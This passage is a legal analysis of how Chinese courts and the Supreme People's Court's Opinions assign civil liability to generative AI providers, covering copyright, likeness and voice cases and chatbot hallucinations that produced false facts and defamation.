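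The distinction between objects and information is easy to apply but can produce strange results. A talking toy and a phone app may run on the same model and tell a child that a button battery is a sweet. If the child swallows one, the parents could argue that the toy is defective without proving fault, but they would have to prove fault against the maker of the app, even though the injury is the same. A possible justification is that people are less suspicious of objects than of advice, but this seems unlikely to be true of small children.

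### The open-source exemption

A developer that publishes its software for anyone to use cannot supervise its users. Liu Xinyuan's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another report in the court's newspaper, summarises how the Opinions deal with this. Judges should consider the type of licence, any restrictions on use, the developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed, and may reduce the developer's liability accordingly. If a developer provides free, open-source code modules and publicly explains their functions and risks, a court may find that it is not liable in tort.

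The wording closely resembles a clause in the model AI law that Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted, so the academic draft seems to have had some influence. Shen argues that the exemption is justified because the developer charges nothing and cannot control what others do later.

Fang objects that the boundaries of liability for open- and closed-source models remain unclear. The word "modules" is one reason. A library that resizes images is clearly a code module, but the downloadable parameters of a whole language model may not be. Excluding them would be unfortunate, since the developer has no more control over a downloaded model than over a downloaded library. But the developer did choose the training data, and a judge could ask whether it removed sexual images of real people before release. The exemption would not protect the man who retrained an open-source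 image model to make fake nudes and sold it, because he charged for it and promoted the harmful use.

### What the court left blank

The judges could not agree on whether AI-generated work can be copyrighted or whether training on protected works without permission is infringement, and the Opinions leave both questions open. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual-property division, said that views had differed widely during drafting, according to Liu Yan. For now the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers on an internal question platform.

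Some gaps in the rules on damages have received less attention. Article 7 covers only personality rights, so courts would apply the general factors in Article 3 to the case of a user who loses savings or falls ill after following a chatbot's advice. Under Article 2, judges are to divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users, and to distinguish general from specialised models, but the article does not explain how. If company B's companion app runs on company A's model and defames someone, the victim can notify B, which can add a filter. It is unclear whether a notice to A would oblige it to change a model that hundreds of other companies use.

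### How much the injured person receives

Damages in Chinese law are mostly compensatory. For physical injury, Article 1179 covers medical and nursing costs, lost income, and payments for disability or death. For financial loss from a violation of personality rights, Article 1182 allows the claimant to recover either the loss suffered or the infringer's profit. If neither is clear, the judge sets the amount. The Supreme People's Court's provisions on personality rights online cap that amount at 500,000 yuan and let claimants recover the reasonable costs of stopping the infringement, including lawyers' fees. Article 1183 also allows compensation for serious mental harm.

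Small damages limit how far civil liability can deter a large provider. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly calls a swindler has usually lost little that a court can measure, and will hesitate to spend months in court for a few thousand yuan. The provider's profit from one bad answer is also close to zero. Deterrence therefore depends much more on regulators than on private claims, except in cases of death, serious injury or large-scale copying.

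### Content producer, online service or manufacturer?

Chinese scholars argued about which kind of company a provider resembles for three years before the court chose the analogy with online services.

The case for treating the provider as a content producer is that its own model composed the answer, whereas a forum carries what other people wrote. The provider also chose the data and earns money from the result. But it did not choose the particular sentence, which depends partly on the user's prompt, and no employee read it. A newspaper editor can check a story before printing it. This difference weakens the comparison with publishers, but the answer is still not third-party content like a forum post.

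Xu Wei, a civil-law scholar, prefers to treat the provider as a new kind of online service and to adapt the notice rule. The drafting group took a similar approach. According to Jiang, it argued that infringement through generative AI closely resembles older online infringement in its parties, the values at stake and its circumstances. The resemblance is close when a user sets out to make a fake picture, but much weaker when the model invents a crime in answer to an innocent question, because the original safe harbour protected companies from liability for other people's wrongs. The analogy is still practical, because every provider can act on specific complaints.

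Those who would treat providers as manufacturers argue that a model is mass-produced, that users cannot inspect it, and that its maker can spread the cost of accidents across all customers. However, the Product Quality Law covers goods processed or manufactured for sale, and a conversation fits this description poorly. Wang Liming, who argued for fault liability in *生成式人工智能侵权的法律应对* (2023), objects on economic grounds, warning about the effect on innovation. His objection is weaker for medical chatbots, where a company can test a limited range of answers thoroughly, than for a general model that people ask about everything.

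Yang Xianbin, another civil-law scholar, proposes supplementary liability for the provider. The victim first claims from the user who caused the harm, and the provider pays only what the user cannot. Chinese law already applies a similar rule to hotels and shopping centres that fail to protect guests from a third party's attack. The user pays first because someone who makes a fake nude is more to blame than the company whose filter missed it. But the woman in the picture may never identify the user, and joint liability would let her claim from the provider without finding him or her. The proposal also does not help when a model causes harm without any wrongdoing by a user, because there is then no user liability to supplement.

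The Academy's model law would presume fault for higher-risk AI activities on a "negative list" and keep ordinary fault liability for the rest. Companies would then have to disprove fault in the cases where the harm is likely to be worst. This approach fits the existing structure of the Civil Code, but only the legislature could adopt it.

### One answer, two injured people

A user named Chen asks a chatbot which local wild mushrooms are safe to eat. It recommends a poisonous species and adds, falsely, that a trader named Lin has been fined for selling toxic mushrooms. Chen eats the mushrooms and pays 30,000 yuan in hospital bills. Other users receive the same answer, and Lin loses 40,000 yuan in sales before she notifies the provider. The provider could have acted at once but waits three weeks, and she loses another 20,000 yuan in that time.

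| Label for the provider | Lin, the trader | Chen, the user |
|---|---|---|
| Content producer | 60,000 yuan if a reasonable producer would have checked the claim, otherwise 20,000 | 30,000 yuan if a reasonable producer would have checked the advice, otherwise nothing |
| Online service | 20,000 yuan, for the harm after her notice | Nothing, unless the provider already knew or should have known |
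| Manufacturer | Probably nothing, because lost sales are not a danger to people or property | 30,000 yuan without proof of fault, if the answer counts as a defect |

Lin would probably recover nothing if the company were treated as a manufacturer, even though that label looks the strictest. If the company were treated as a content producer, it would be liable only if it were at fault, meaning that it had not taken the care expected of a publisher.

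Under the Opinions, Lin would probably recover 20,000 yuan and her reasonable legal costs. To get the other 40,000, she would have to prove that the provider's precautions were inadequate before she complained. Article 7 does not cover Chen's case because his injury is to his health, so the result depends on Article 3. He would argue that the provider should have tested for questions about poisonous food because they are an obvious danger. The provider would reply that it displayed a warning to check with an expert, and the judge might reduce his damages for his own carelessness. Chen also has a contract with the provider, and Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any term in it that excuses the provider from liability for physical injury.

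### How Article 9 of the Interim Measures fits

The Interim Measures classify the provider as a content producer, while the Supreme People's Court treats it much like an online service. The two positions can coexist because they serve different purposes. The CAC needs someone to regulate, and only the provider can build filters into the model. Article 9 of the Measures leaves the consequences to other laws, so a civil judge turns to the Civil Code, which requires fault. The Supreme People's Court does not list the Interim Measures among the legal bases of the Opinions.

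Awkwardly, the CAC may treat a provider as the producer of a rumour about Lin and order it to correct its model, while a court finds that the provider owes her nothing for the same output in the weeks before she notified it. The aim of preventing harm partly justifies this difference, since an order to correct the model protects everyone and costs the provider less than open-ended damages. But the order does little for Lin, who has lost 40,000 yuan through no fault of her own.

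The administrative duties can still help Lin prove fault. A company that never set up the complaints channel required by Article 15 of the Measures should not be able to defend itself by saying that it received no notice. Article 14 requires a provider to stop illegal output once it discovers the output, even if nobody has complained. If Lin can show that the provider's staff found the false claim during a routine test in the first week, she no longer has to rely on the date of her own notice.

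## Is a provider liable when a user makes it copy a protected work or a real person?

In Lin's case the model invented a falsehood nobody had asked for, but copying usually starts with a user's request. If a user types the name of a famous cartoon hero and an image generator draws the character, the provider can argue that the user did the copying. Chinese courts have accepted this argument from some providers and rejected it from others.

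### Direct and indirect infringement

Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner of a work, including reproducing it, adapting it and making it available online. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a statutory exception infringes directly. Anyone who helps or encourages another person to do so infringes indirectly and shares liability with that person under Article 1169 of the Civil Code.

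If the staff of a print shop scan a novel and sell copies, the shop infringes directly. If the shop only rents out a self-service copier, the customer who copies the novel is the direct infringer, and the shop is liable only if it knew or should have known about the copying and did nothing. An image generator fits neither case well, because the user chooses what to copy, as at the copier, but does not have to bring the original.

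In cases about a person's face, name or voice, judges tend to ask a similar question, namely whether the company supplied neutral technology or supplied the content.

### The AI companion

The oldest of the main cases concerned a bookkeeping app. The Beijing Internet Court summarises it in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight typical AI cases. Users could create an "AI companion" and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend, brother or mother. Many chose a celebrity surnamed He and uploaded photographs of him.

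The company's algorithm sorted these characters by relationship and recommended them to other users. Through the app's feature for training a character, users uploaded lines, photographs and animated images. Some users helped review the uploads, and the software sorted the results into a stock of material. During a chat, the character sent pictures of He and flirtatious lines that suited the topic.

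He sued for infringement of his name, his likeness and his general personality rights, which protect dignity and freedom. The court agreed on all three. The app had used his whole public persona without consent, and users could easily feel that they were dealing with the real man.

The court also held the company liable as a content provider rather than a neutral technology provider, because its rules and algorithms organised and encouraged users to make the infringing material and the app's core function depended on that material. The court ordered a public apology and damages for financial loss and mental harm, though its summary does not give the amount. The company appealed and then withdrew its appeal.

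The company was liable even though users had supplied the photographs, because it had built its product around them. The outcome would be less certain if one user had secretly made a companion from photographs of a former girlfriend and the app had neither sorted nor recommended it. In another case in the collection, a member of a photography chat group used AI software to turn another member's profile picture into topless images, and continued after being told to stop. The court held the user liable for harming the victim's likeness, reputation and dignity. The victim had not sued the software's maker.

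### Ultraman in Guangzhou

A Shanghai company with rights in Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, sued the operator of a website that offered AI chat and image generation. The site produced pictures of Ultraman when users typed prompts containing his name. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, note that the operator had not trained the model and had obtained the image function from a third party.

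The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the case on 8 February 2024. It found that the pictures copied or adapted protected elements of the character, and that the operator had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. Ran, Huang and colleagues, whose article is discussed below, list the right to communicate works online instead of adaptation. The court ordered the operator to take technical measures to stop users from generating such pictures, and to pay 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's expenses.

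Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, describe this as an objective, or strict, standard. The court found infringement without asking what the operator knew, what it could control or what part the user had played, and considered fault only when it assessed damages. This differs less from ordinary fault liability than "strict" suggests, because Chinese law generally does not require fault for a court to order an infringer to stop.

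The findings on fault are the weaker part of the judgment. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists them in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025): the site had no complaints channel, no warning about possible infringement and no conspicuous label on its pictures. These are mostly shortcomings under administrative rules, and not all of them contributed to the copying. A label would have told users that AI made the picture, but the picture would still have shown Ultraman. The lack of a complaints channel is more relevant, because the owner could have used one to ask for a block before suing.

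### Ultraman in Hangzhou

The same claimant sued over the same character in Hangzhou, but the service worked differently. Its users could train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts a large image model to reliably draw a particular character or style. A user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and trained the add-on. The site let the user publish it with a cover and sample pictures. Other users could then combine it with a base model and type a prompt to generate pictures of Ultraman.

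On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim of direct infringement. Users had given the commands that determined the content, and they had decided who would see it. The company had neither uploaded the reference pictures nor published the results, and there was no evidence that it had conspired with users.

The court then considered whether the company had infringed indirectly by helping its users. According to Ran and colleagues, it looked at the nature of the service, the fame of the work, how obvious the infringement was, how widely generative AI could spread it, the company's business model and profits, and its preventive measures. The court concluded that the company should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable care, so it was liable for contributing to the infringement of the owner's right to communicate the work online.

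The company had to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering those add-ons, take measures against further infringement and pay 30,000 yuan, including expenses. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024.

The claimant also wanted the site to delete everything related to Ultraman. The court refused, and lawyers disagree about why. Ma and colleagues say the court recognised data input and training as fair use, which the law allows without permission. Ran and colleagues, who quote the court's passage on this, say it concerned users who study or appreciate stored pictures without publishing them, or who have a licence. The second reading is more convincing, because users had trained the add-ons and nobody had shown that the company trained its base model on Ultraman. The case therefore settles little about whether AI developers may train on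 protected works.

### Why the courts refused a general duty to screen

The Hangzhou court held that providers have no general obligation to check all content in advance, because they cannot fully control or monitor what users enter or what a model generates. Ma and colleagues add that courts see such a duty as an undue burden that would hold back the industry. The position also follows a Supreme People's Court interpretation, in force since 2013, which says a court should not find an online service at fault merely because it did not actively review its users' posts for copyright infringement.

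Xiong also argues that strict filtering raises costs most for small companies, which cannot buy licences or build filters as easily as large ones. Xiong adds that it blocks lawful use, because the same picture may be infringing when used on a merchandise site but harmless on a fan's own computer, and a system that receives only the prompt cannot distinguish the two.

A company can still be expected to block a famous character that its service draws every day. Civil law is also in some tension with the national security standard, which counts copyright infringement as a risk and calls for providers to screen prompts. A provider may have to filter to satisfy the regulator, even though the owner of a little-known drawing cannot demand the same filtering in a civil court.

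### Medusa in Shanghai

On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai reached a different result on very similar facts. A user uploaded pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*, to an AI image site, used them to train an add-on, and published it. Other users then generated lookalikes with the add-on. The character's owner sued both the uploader and the site.

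The court found that the user, not the site, had directly infringed the rights of reproduction and online communication. The site was not liable for helping the user because it had met its duty of care and so was not at fault.

The court had not published its judgment when Ma and colleagues wrote, so it was unclear which precautions had protected the site from liability. They list the measures that generally count in a provider's favour: a complaints channel, a user agreement that urges respect for intellectual property, and filters for prompts and keywords. The character's name may also have mattered. A provider can easily block "Ultraman", but "Medusa" is also a figure from Greek myth, and blocking the word would stop many people from drawing the mythical figure.

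### The AI voice

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided what Newsgd calls China's first case of infringement by an AI-generated voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin found works in Yin's voice on popular apps and traced them to a text-to-speech service. A media company had paid Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave audio to a software company, which built a synthetic voice from a single recording. The software company sold the voice through another company's cloud platform, and the text-to-speech provider bought it from a reseller and connected to it by a programming interface.

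Yin sued all five. The court held that a synthetic voice falls under a person's voice rights if the general public, or the relevant part of it, can link it to that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. Copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. The media company and the software company had to compensate Yin for financial losses, but the court's summary again omits the amount.

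The text-to-speech provider, the cloud platform and the reseller were not at fault and paid no damages, but the provider still had to apologise in writing, as did the software company. So a company that buys a finished voice in good faith may avoid paying damages but still be held responsible for using it. This protects innocent buyers, but it meant Yin could recover damages only if the two companies at the start of the chain were able to pay.

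### What decided each case

| Case | Who supplied the material | The provider's part | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion, Beijing | Users uploaded photographs and lines | Sorted the material and recommended the character | Apology and damages |
| Ultraman, Guangzhou | User typed a name into a service using a third party's model | Offered the service without a complaints channel or warnings | 10,000 yuan for direct infringement |
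| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Users uploaded pictures and trained add-ons | Hosted and displayed the add-ons with too few precautions | 30,000 yuan for indirect infringement |
| Medusa, Shanghai | One user uploaded pictures and trained an add-on | Hosted the add-on with adequate precautions | Not liable |
| Voice, Beijing | Media company supplied recordings | Bought a finished voice and offered it to users | Written apology, no damages |

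In the copyright cases, the source of the pictures largely explains whether the court looked for direct or indirect infringement. The Guangzhou users had only typed a prompt, and the court held the operator liable for reproducing the character. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the agreement when they say all three regions find no direct infringement if users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results.

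A provider's ability to prevent a particular copy seems a better test of liability than its control over the model. The Guangzhou operator faced the strictest standard even though it had not built the model and probably could not have retrained it. It did control how prompts were handled before they reached the model, so it could have blocked those containing "Ultraman" without access to the model itself.

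Ease of prevention also best explains why the Hangzhou site lost and the Shanghai site won, since users supplied the pictures in both cases. Profit is harder to use as a test. Ma and colleagues say that providers who gain economically owe a higher duty of care, but nearly every commercial provider gains something. Profit becomes a useful test when a court asks whether the company earned money from the infringing item itself.

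The Beijing Internet Court ruled on a trading site's liability in a case about virtual humans, which are computer-made characters with their own fans. A former employee of one of the characters' makers had sold digital models of two of them on the site. The court held the seller liable but not the site, after considering what service the site provided, how far it had intervened, whether it profited directly, and how well known the characters and the listing were. One character had more than 4.4 million followers, so fame alone did not make the site liable.

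### Xiong Qi's case for the safe harbour

Xiong argues that courts should apply the safe harbour (notice and necessary measures) to image generators by analogy. He says the Interim Measures cannot settle copyright liability because they are public law and mix up providing a service with producing content. In his view, liability should depend on what the company actually did.

He gives three reasons not to treat the company as a supplier of content. The infringing picture did not exist on its servers before the user asked for it. The company cannot decide which elements the picture will contain, and the same prompt may give a different result next time. The company delivers the picture to one user, who then decides whether to publish it.

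Xiong compares generators with two older services. Like a storage host, a generator depends on stored material. Like a search engine, it responds to unpredictable user input and is meant to give users what they want. He notes that American courts extended the rules for storage hosts to file sharing, online marketplaces and video sites instead of inventing a new category each time. The European Union created special duties for large content-sharing services in 2019, but kept those services within the existing class of storage hosts. Xiong infers that China should also adapt familiar rules while the technology is changing fast.

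On this approach, a provider should have known about an infringement if it steered users towards it, for example by offering "draw Ultraman" as a ready-made prompt. It would not have to adjust its model in advance or delete particular works from the training data, because nobody can yet reliably trace a copy to its cause. If evidence shows that a specific prompt repeatedly produces an infringing result, the provider should modify the relevant parameters. After a valid notice, it should also warn users that the output may infringe and give them a way to contest the complaint.

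### The objection that a generator makes the picture

Storage hosts and search engines handle files that someone else put online, so the copyright owner has another infringer to sue, whereas an image generator makes the picture itself. Xiong accepts that users receive new content but thinks the company's passive role matters more.

His three reasons work better against a claim about communicating a work to the public than against a claim about reproduction. A company can infringe the right of reproduction without showing the copy to the public, and that right was one of those at issue in the Guangzhou case. He replies that a model does not cut pieces out of existing works. This fairly describes how models usually work, but it matters less when the output is recognisably Ultraman.

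The analogy also works poorly when users keep their pictures private. Chinese copyright law lets people use a published work for their own study or appreciation. A fan who generates an Ultraman picture and keeps it on her phone may therefore not be infringing, which may leave the provider with no infringement to assist. A company could then serve a million such fans and owe the copyright owner nothing. The problem did not arise in the Hangzhou case because users had published their add-ons and pictures.

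Xiong's argument is therefore strong for sites like the one in Hangzhou, which stored and displayed users' files, and weaker for a plain generator like the one in Guangzhou. This difference makes the two Ultraman judgments easier to reconcile, even though the courts reasoned differently. Xiong's list of remedies also seems too short. He admits that changing a model's parameters is difficult, but filtering a famous name is easy. A filter will miss a prompt that describes a silver and red giant without naming Ultraman, but it will stop the most common requests.

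### What the Supreme Court Opinions change for copyright

Article 12 of the Opinions requires judges to divide responsibility for AI output that infringes copyright among developers, providers and users. They must consider the type of service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's degree of participation, the measures taken and the profits made. Judge Li Jian explained in Liu Yan's report that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, and that it matters who "fed" the model its training data. A party cannot avoid liability merely by saying that AI made the picture.

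This largely confirms the Hangzhou approach. A judge would now find it difficult to award damages simply because a service had generated a protected character. The Guangzhou operator would probably still lose because it had taken few precautions, but the judge would have to consider the third party that supplied the model. Unlike Article 7 on personality rights, which ties liability to a notice, Article 12 lets a copyright owner rely on poor precautions without having complained first, as in Hangzhou, where the company should have known about the infringement.

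The rules on evidence go further than the judgments did. The owner must offer preliminary proof that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. If the developer denies infringement, the court should order it to produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process, an explanation of how the model runs and, where necessary, the scientific theory behind it. In An Ranran's report for the business outlet Yicai, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls this duty the provision's biggest breakthrough because it opens the "black box" to judges.

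The records matter because a copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work, as well as that the result is similar. If the records show that no picture of the character was in the training data, the developer can argue that the likeness arose independently. If they show thousands, the owner can use them to prove access. But the duty falls on developers, so a provider that only calls another company's model, as in Guangzhou, does not hold these records, and the owner may have to sue the developer too.

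Under the Opinions, users are also liable for copyright infringement if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and used AI to generate something substantially similar, unless an exemption such as fair use applies. The Shanghai user who trained an add-on on pictures of Medusa clearly meets this test, but a user who asks for "a hero" and unknowingly receives Ultraman does not.

The Opinions leave open whether training infringes. According to the drafters' commentary, which An summarises, one side compared training with human learning and said that training does not normally reproduce works or affect their ordinary use. It also argued that developers could not afford to get permission from millions of scattered owners. The other side replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that training varies too much for a single rule, and that the statute's fair-use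 provisions do not cover training.

The add-on models support the argument against a single rule for all training. A general model trained on billions of pictures learns about light, anatomy and style, and a picture of Ultraman contributes very little. An add-on trained only on Ultraman has no purpose except to draw him. A court could reasonably allow the first kind of training and forbid the second without waiting for the legislature to settle the whole question.

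### What they change for faces and voices

Under Article 4 of the Supreme Court Opinions, anyone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable virtual figure, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights unless a statute provides otherwise. Making the figure or a synthetic voice behave improperly or state falsehoods also infringes the right to reputation if it makes people think less of the person. Close relatives can sue over unauthorised digital copies of the dead. According to Jiang, the court's adjudication committee asked the drafters to add this protection.

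For voices, Article 4 uses the same three features as the Beijing judgment: timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. It applies where someone has used the person's voice as training material. That wording would not cover a company that trained its model on recordings of a hired imitator, though the imitated person could still sue under the Civil Code.

The companion case matches neither situation in Article 7 of the Opinions, because the fans of He prompted the content without malice and used the app as the company had designed it. Article 4 is simpler to apply because it covers whoever makes and uses the digital figure, which can include a company that sorts, promotes and profits from such figures. If courts instead treated every such app as a neutral service until someone complained, celebrities would have to send notices about thousands of characters that the app was recommending.

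## Is a provider liable when its model states something false?

A chatbot asked a factual question may hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false statement as true. A court in Hangzhou rejected one well-known claim over a hallucination, and a court in Nanjing upheld another.

### The college campus

In March 2025 a man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot that a technology company had built on its own model. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan province, and its answer contained wrong information about a campus. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an, 2026) reports that when Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he pasted in admissions details from the college's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue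 in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

Liang sued in July for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the answer had misled him and that the company had promised to pay. The company replied that it had taken proper care, that a model's output was not a promise by the company, and that Liang had lost nothing. In December 2025 the court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

### Can a chatbot promise money on a company's behalf?

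In Chinese civil law, a promise binds someone only if it is that person's "declaration of intent", an outward expression of the wish to create a legal effect. The court held that the offer of 100,000 yuan was not anyone's declaration of intent.

Only people and organisations have legal status under the Civil Code, so the model could not make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company also had not used the model as a tool to set or convey such an offer. The court added that social understanding and trade practice did not yet give Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise, and that the company had never indicated it would stand by whatever the model wrote.

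The stronger reason not to hold this company liable is that it had not set up its chatbot to offer anyone money. The model's lack of legal status is not enough on its own, because a ticket machine has no legal status either, and its owner must still honour the tickets. The E-Commerce Law also binds a business to contracts it makes through an automated system.

A retailer that connects a chatbot to its payment system and lets it approve refunds has done so, and would probably have to pay a refund that the chatbot approved by mistake. The case is harder if a shop's chatbot may only answer questions but invents a 20% discount. Shops offer discounts, so the customer has better reason to believe the offer than Liang had. The court's word "yet" also leaves room for a different result once people routinely do business with AI agents.

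### Why the court called the chatbot a service

Liang would not have needed to prove fault if the court had treated the chatbot as a defective product. The court instead classified it as a service, following the wording of the Interim Measures, and gave four reasons for applying ordinary fault liability. A general chatbot has no specific use for which its quality could be inspected. Its output is not normally highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. No-fault liability might burden providers too heavily and restrict the industry.

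The point about danger is the weakest of these, because the Civil Code treats highly dangerous activities, such as handling explosives, separately from defective products. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty kettle even though kettles are not highly dangerous. The point about inspection is convincing for a chatbot that people ask about anything, but much less so for an app that only calculates drug doses, since a tester can check its answers against a reference book.

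Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, added in a comment published with Song and Wu's report that each output is unique and nobody can fully reproduce it. The Supreme Court Opinions later also made fault liability the default.

### What care the company owed

Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts and suing. These losses are purely financial, with no injury to his body, property or reputation. The court held that such losses do not by themselves make the company's conduct unlawful, so it had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care.

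It set out three duties. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them directly at the right moment when important interests are at stake. It must also use common industry techniques to make answers more reliable, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before answering.

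CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court read the accuracy clause in Article 4 of the Interim Measures as requiring effective measures, not error-free results. The court considered it technically infeasible to check every answer for accuracy. On accuracy, the court sided with those who read "effective measures" as a standard for the provider's process.

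The company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a Zhejiang legal newspaper, the company told users on screen that the content was for reference only and that they should check it carefully. The company also used retrieval and several layers of safeguards, and had completed its security assessment and filing. The filing helped the company show that it had been careful, but a filing would not excuse a provider that had neglected the other precautions.

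The newspaper also cites a Tsinghua University team's finding from February 2025 that several popular models hallucinated at rates above 19% on a factual test. One wrong answer four months later therefore did not suggest unusual carelessness. A company with the same error rate today would have a weaker defence.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he gave the court no evidence of any loss and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his choice of college. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told a newspaper that it was neither realistic nor reasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything, but that they must not use this as an excuse to neglect their duties. It is still largely unclear how far warnings and common techniques protect a provider when a wrong answer has caused real damage.

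### The lawyer and the invented prison sentence

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name on the Chinese search engine Baidu. In September 2024 he found that its suggested searches linked him with crimes and prison. According to the judgment, as reported in Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), Li sent Baidu's legal department a formal letter on 27 September and also complained by email and through hotlines. On 30 September, a search for the length of "lawyer Li Xiaoliang's" sentence returned an AI answer that falsely stated he had received three years for causing an explosion and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe.

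The answer linked to a real criminal judgment against another man with the same name, and Baidu's system had combined that man's conviction with the lawyer's photograph. Another AI answer, responding to a question about Li's release from prison, had correctly stated that he was still practising and that nothing indicated he had ever been in custody.

Li sued for deletion of the false information, an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time and compensation for mental harm, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). Baidu argued that the error happened by chance because the technology was at an early stage, that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the law should protect neutral technology. It also blamed Li's prompt, which asked about a criminal sentence. Li answered that he would never have searched for his own conviction on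 his own initiative, and that he had clicked on a phrase Baidu recommended.

If Baidu's own search suggestions supplied the loaded question, as Li claimed, its defence was particularly weak. But the court found that the suggested searches did not infringe his rights and held Baidu liable only for the AI answer. It found that the text and photograph together clearly pointed to Li, that the accusation was plainly damaging, and that Baidu was at fault in combining them.

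The court in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area ordered a written apology but no damages, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the decision as one of the clearest signs that Chinese courts will hold providers accountable, though without strict liability. Jiang's report on how the Supreme People's Court drafted its Opinions mentions the Hangzhou case alongside another, evidently this one, in which a provider was liable for invented criminal charges.

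Baidu did not apologise within the ten days that the court allowed, so Li had to ask the court to enforce the judgment. By 22 September 2026 he had received the apology, which described hallucinations as hard to avoid anywhere in the world at that time. Baidu had also applied for a retrial, and Li did not yet know whether the court had granted it.

Li then discovered that Baidu's chatbot no longer answered questions about him. When a Red Star reporter asked who he was, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it answered questions about other lawyers normally. Blocking the name is an easy way to prevent another false accusation, but Li needs clients to be able to find him, and the block also affects everyone else called Li Xiaoliang. Li is considering another suit.

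### Cheng Xiao's analysis of defamation by a model

The Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao published an article on this kind of case, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (Cheng 2026), two months before the Nanjing case became widely known. Cheng argues that a model's output is the provider's own act. The model cannot own property or bear liability, so the act must belong to someone else. The developer shapes the output by choosing and labelling the data and designing the algorithm and model, and the rules on generative AI require providers to prevent harmful output. Cheng concludes that a provider cannot rely on the rule of notice and necessary measures to avoid liability.

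Cheng would hold a careless provider liable from the first false accusation, but under Article 7 of the later Supreme Court Opinions, a court may wait for a notice before holding the provider liable. Cheng's position fits cases like Li's better, because no user was trying to defame anyone. Cheng accepts that providers cannot fully control each output, and would still require proof of fault before they pay damages.

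Reputation is what other people think of someone, so Cheng also requires that at least one third person learned of the falsehood. If an actor asks a chatbot about himself and reads a false claim that he evaded tax, the provider has normally not published the claim. If the actor then spreads it himself, he cannot blame the provider. Cheng makes an exception where there is evidence that others saw the claim or were quite likely to see it, for instance because the person is famous.

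Li would have had trouble meeting this test because he made the search himself. Press reports of the judgment name no other reader. The best argument for the Nanjing result is that the answer appeared in a public search engine that was already suggesting similar questions about him, so clients or colleagues could easily have seen it. The same inference would not hold for an answer that depended on one user's long conversation with a chatbot.

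Not every false statement harms a reputation. If a chatbot calls a professor an associate professor, its provider must correct the mistake on request, but the mistake is not defamatory. The prompt also matters, as Cheng explains with an example from American scholars. If a user asks what crimes a named man has committed and the model invents a robbery, the output is a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story in which the man commits a robbery, the output is fiction, and the user is responsible if they pass it off as true. A request for facts to support the claim that he committed a robbery falls between the two, because the output may be invented material for a story or support for something the user believes.

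Cheng's test for fault starts with the provider's legal duties. A provider that breaches a duty meant to prevent false or harmful output is negligent for that reason alone. If it has met its duties, the court asks whether the provider could have prevented the error with the technology available at the time.

Cheng would judge a model more leniently if the user has switched off web search, because the model then has only its trained parameters to work from. With search on, the provider resembles a publisher repeating someone else's report and must make reasonable checks. A real link to a source that supports the claim is enough, even if the source is wrong, since nobody can verify the whole internet. A false link, or a claim that appears in no source, shows negligence.

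Baidu's answer to Li's search contained a genuine link, but the linked judgment did not say that the lawyer in the photograph had committed the crime, so Baidu would also fail Cheng's test. Xu Minchuan of Southeast University reaches the same result in the Legal Daily article, arguing that Baidu had turned its sources into a new falsehood instead of relaying them. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that a Munich court likewise held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries.

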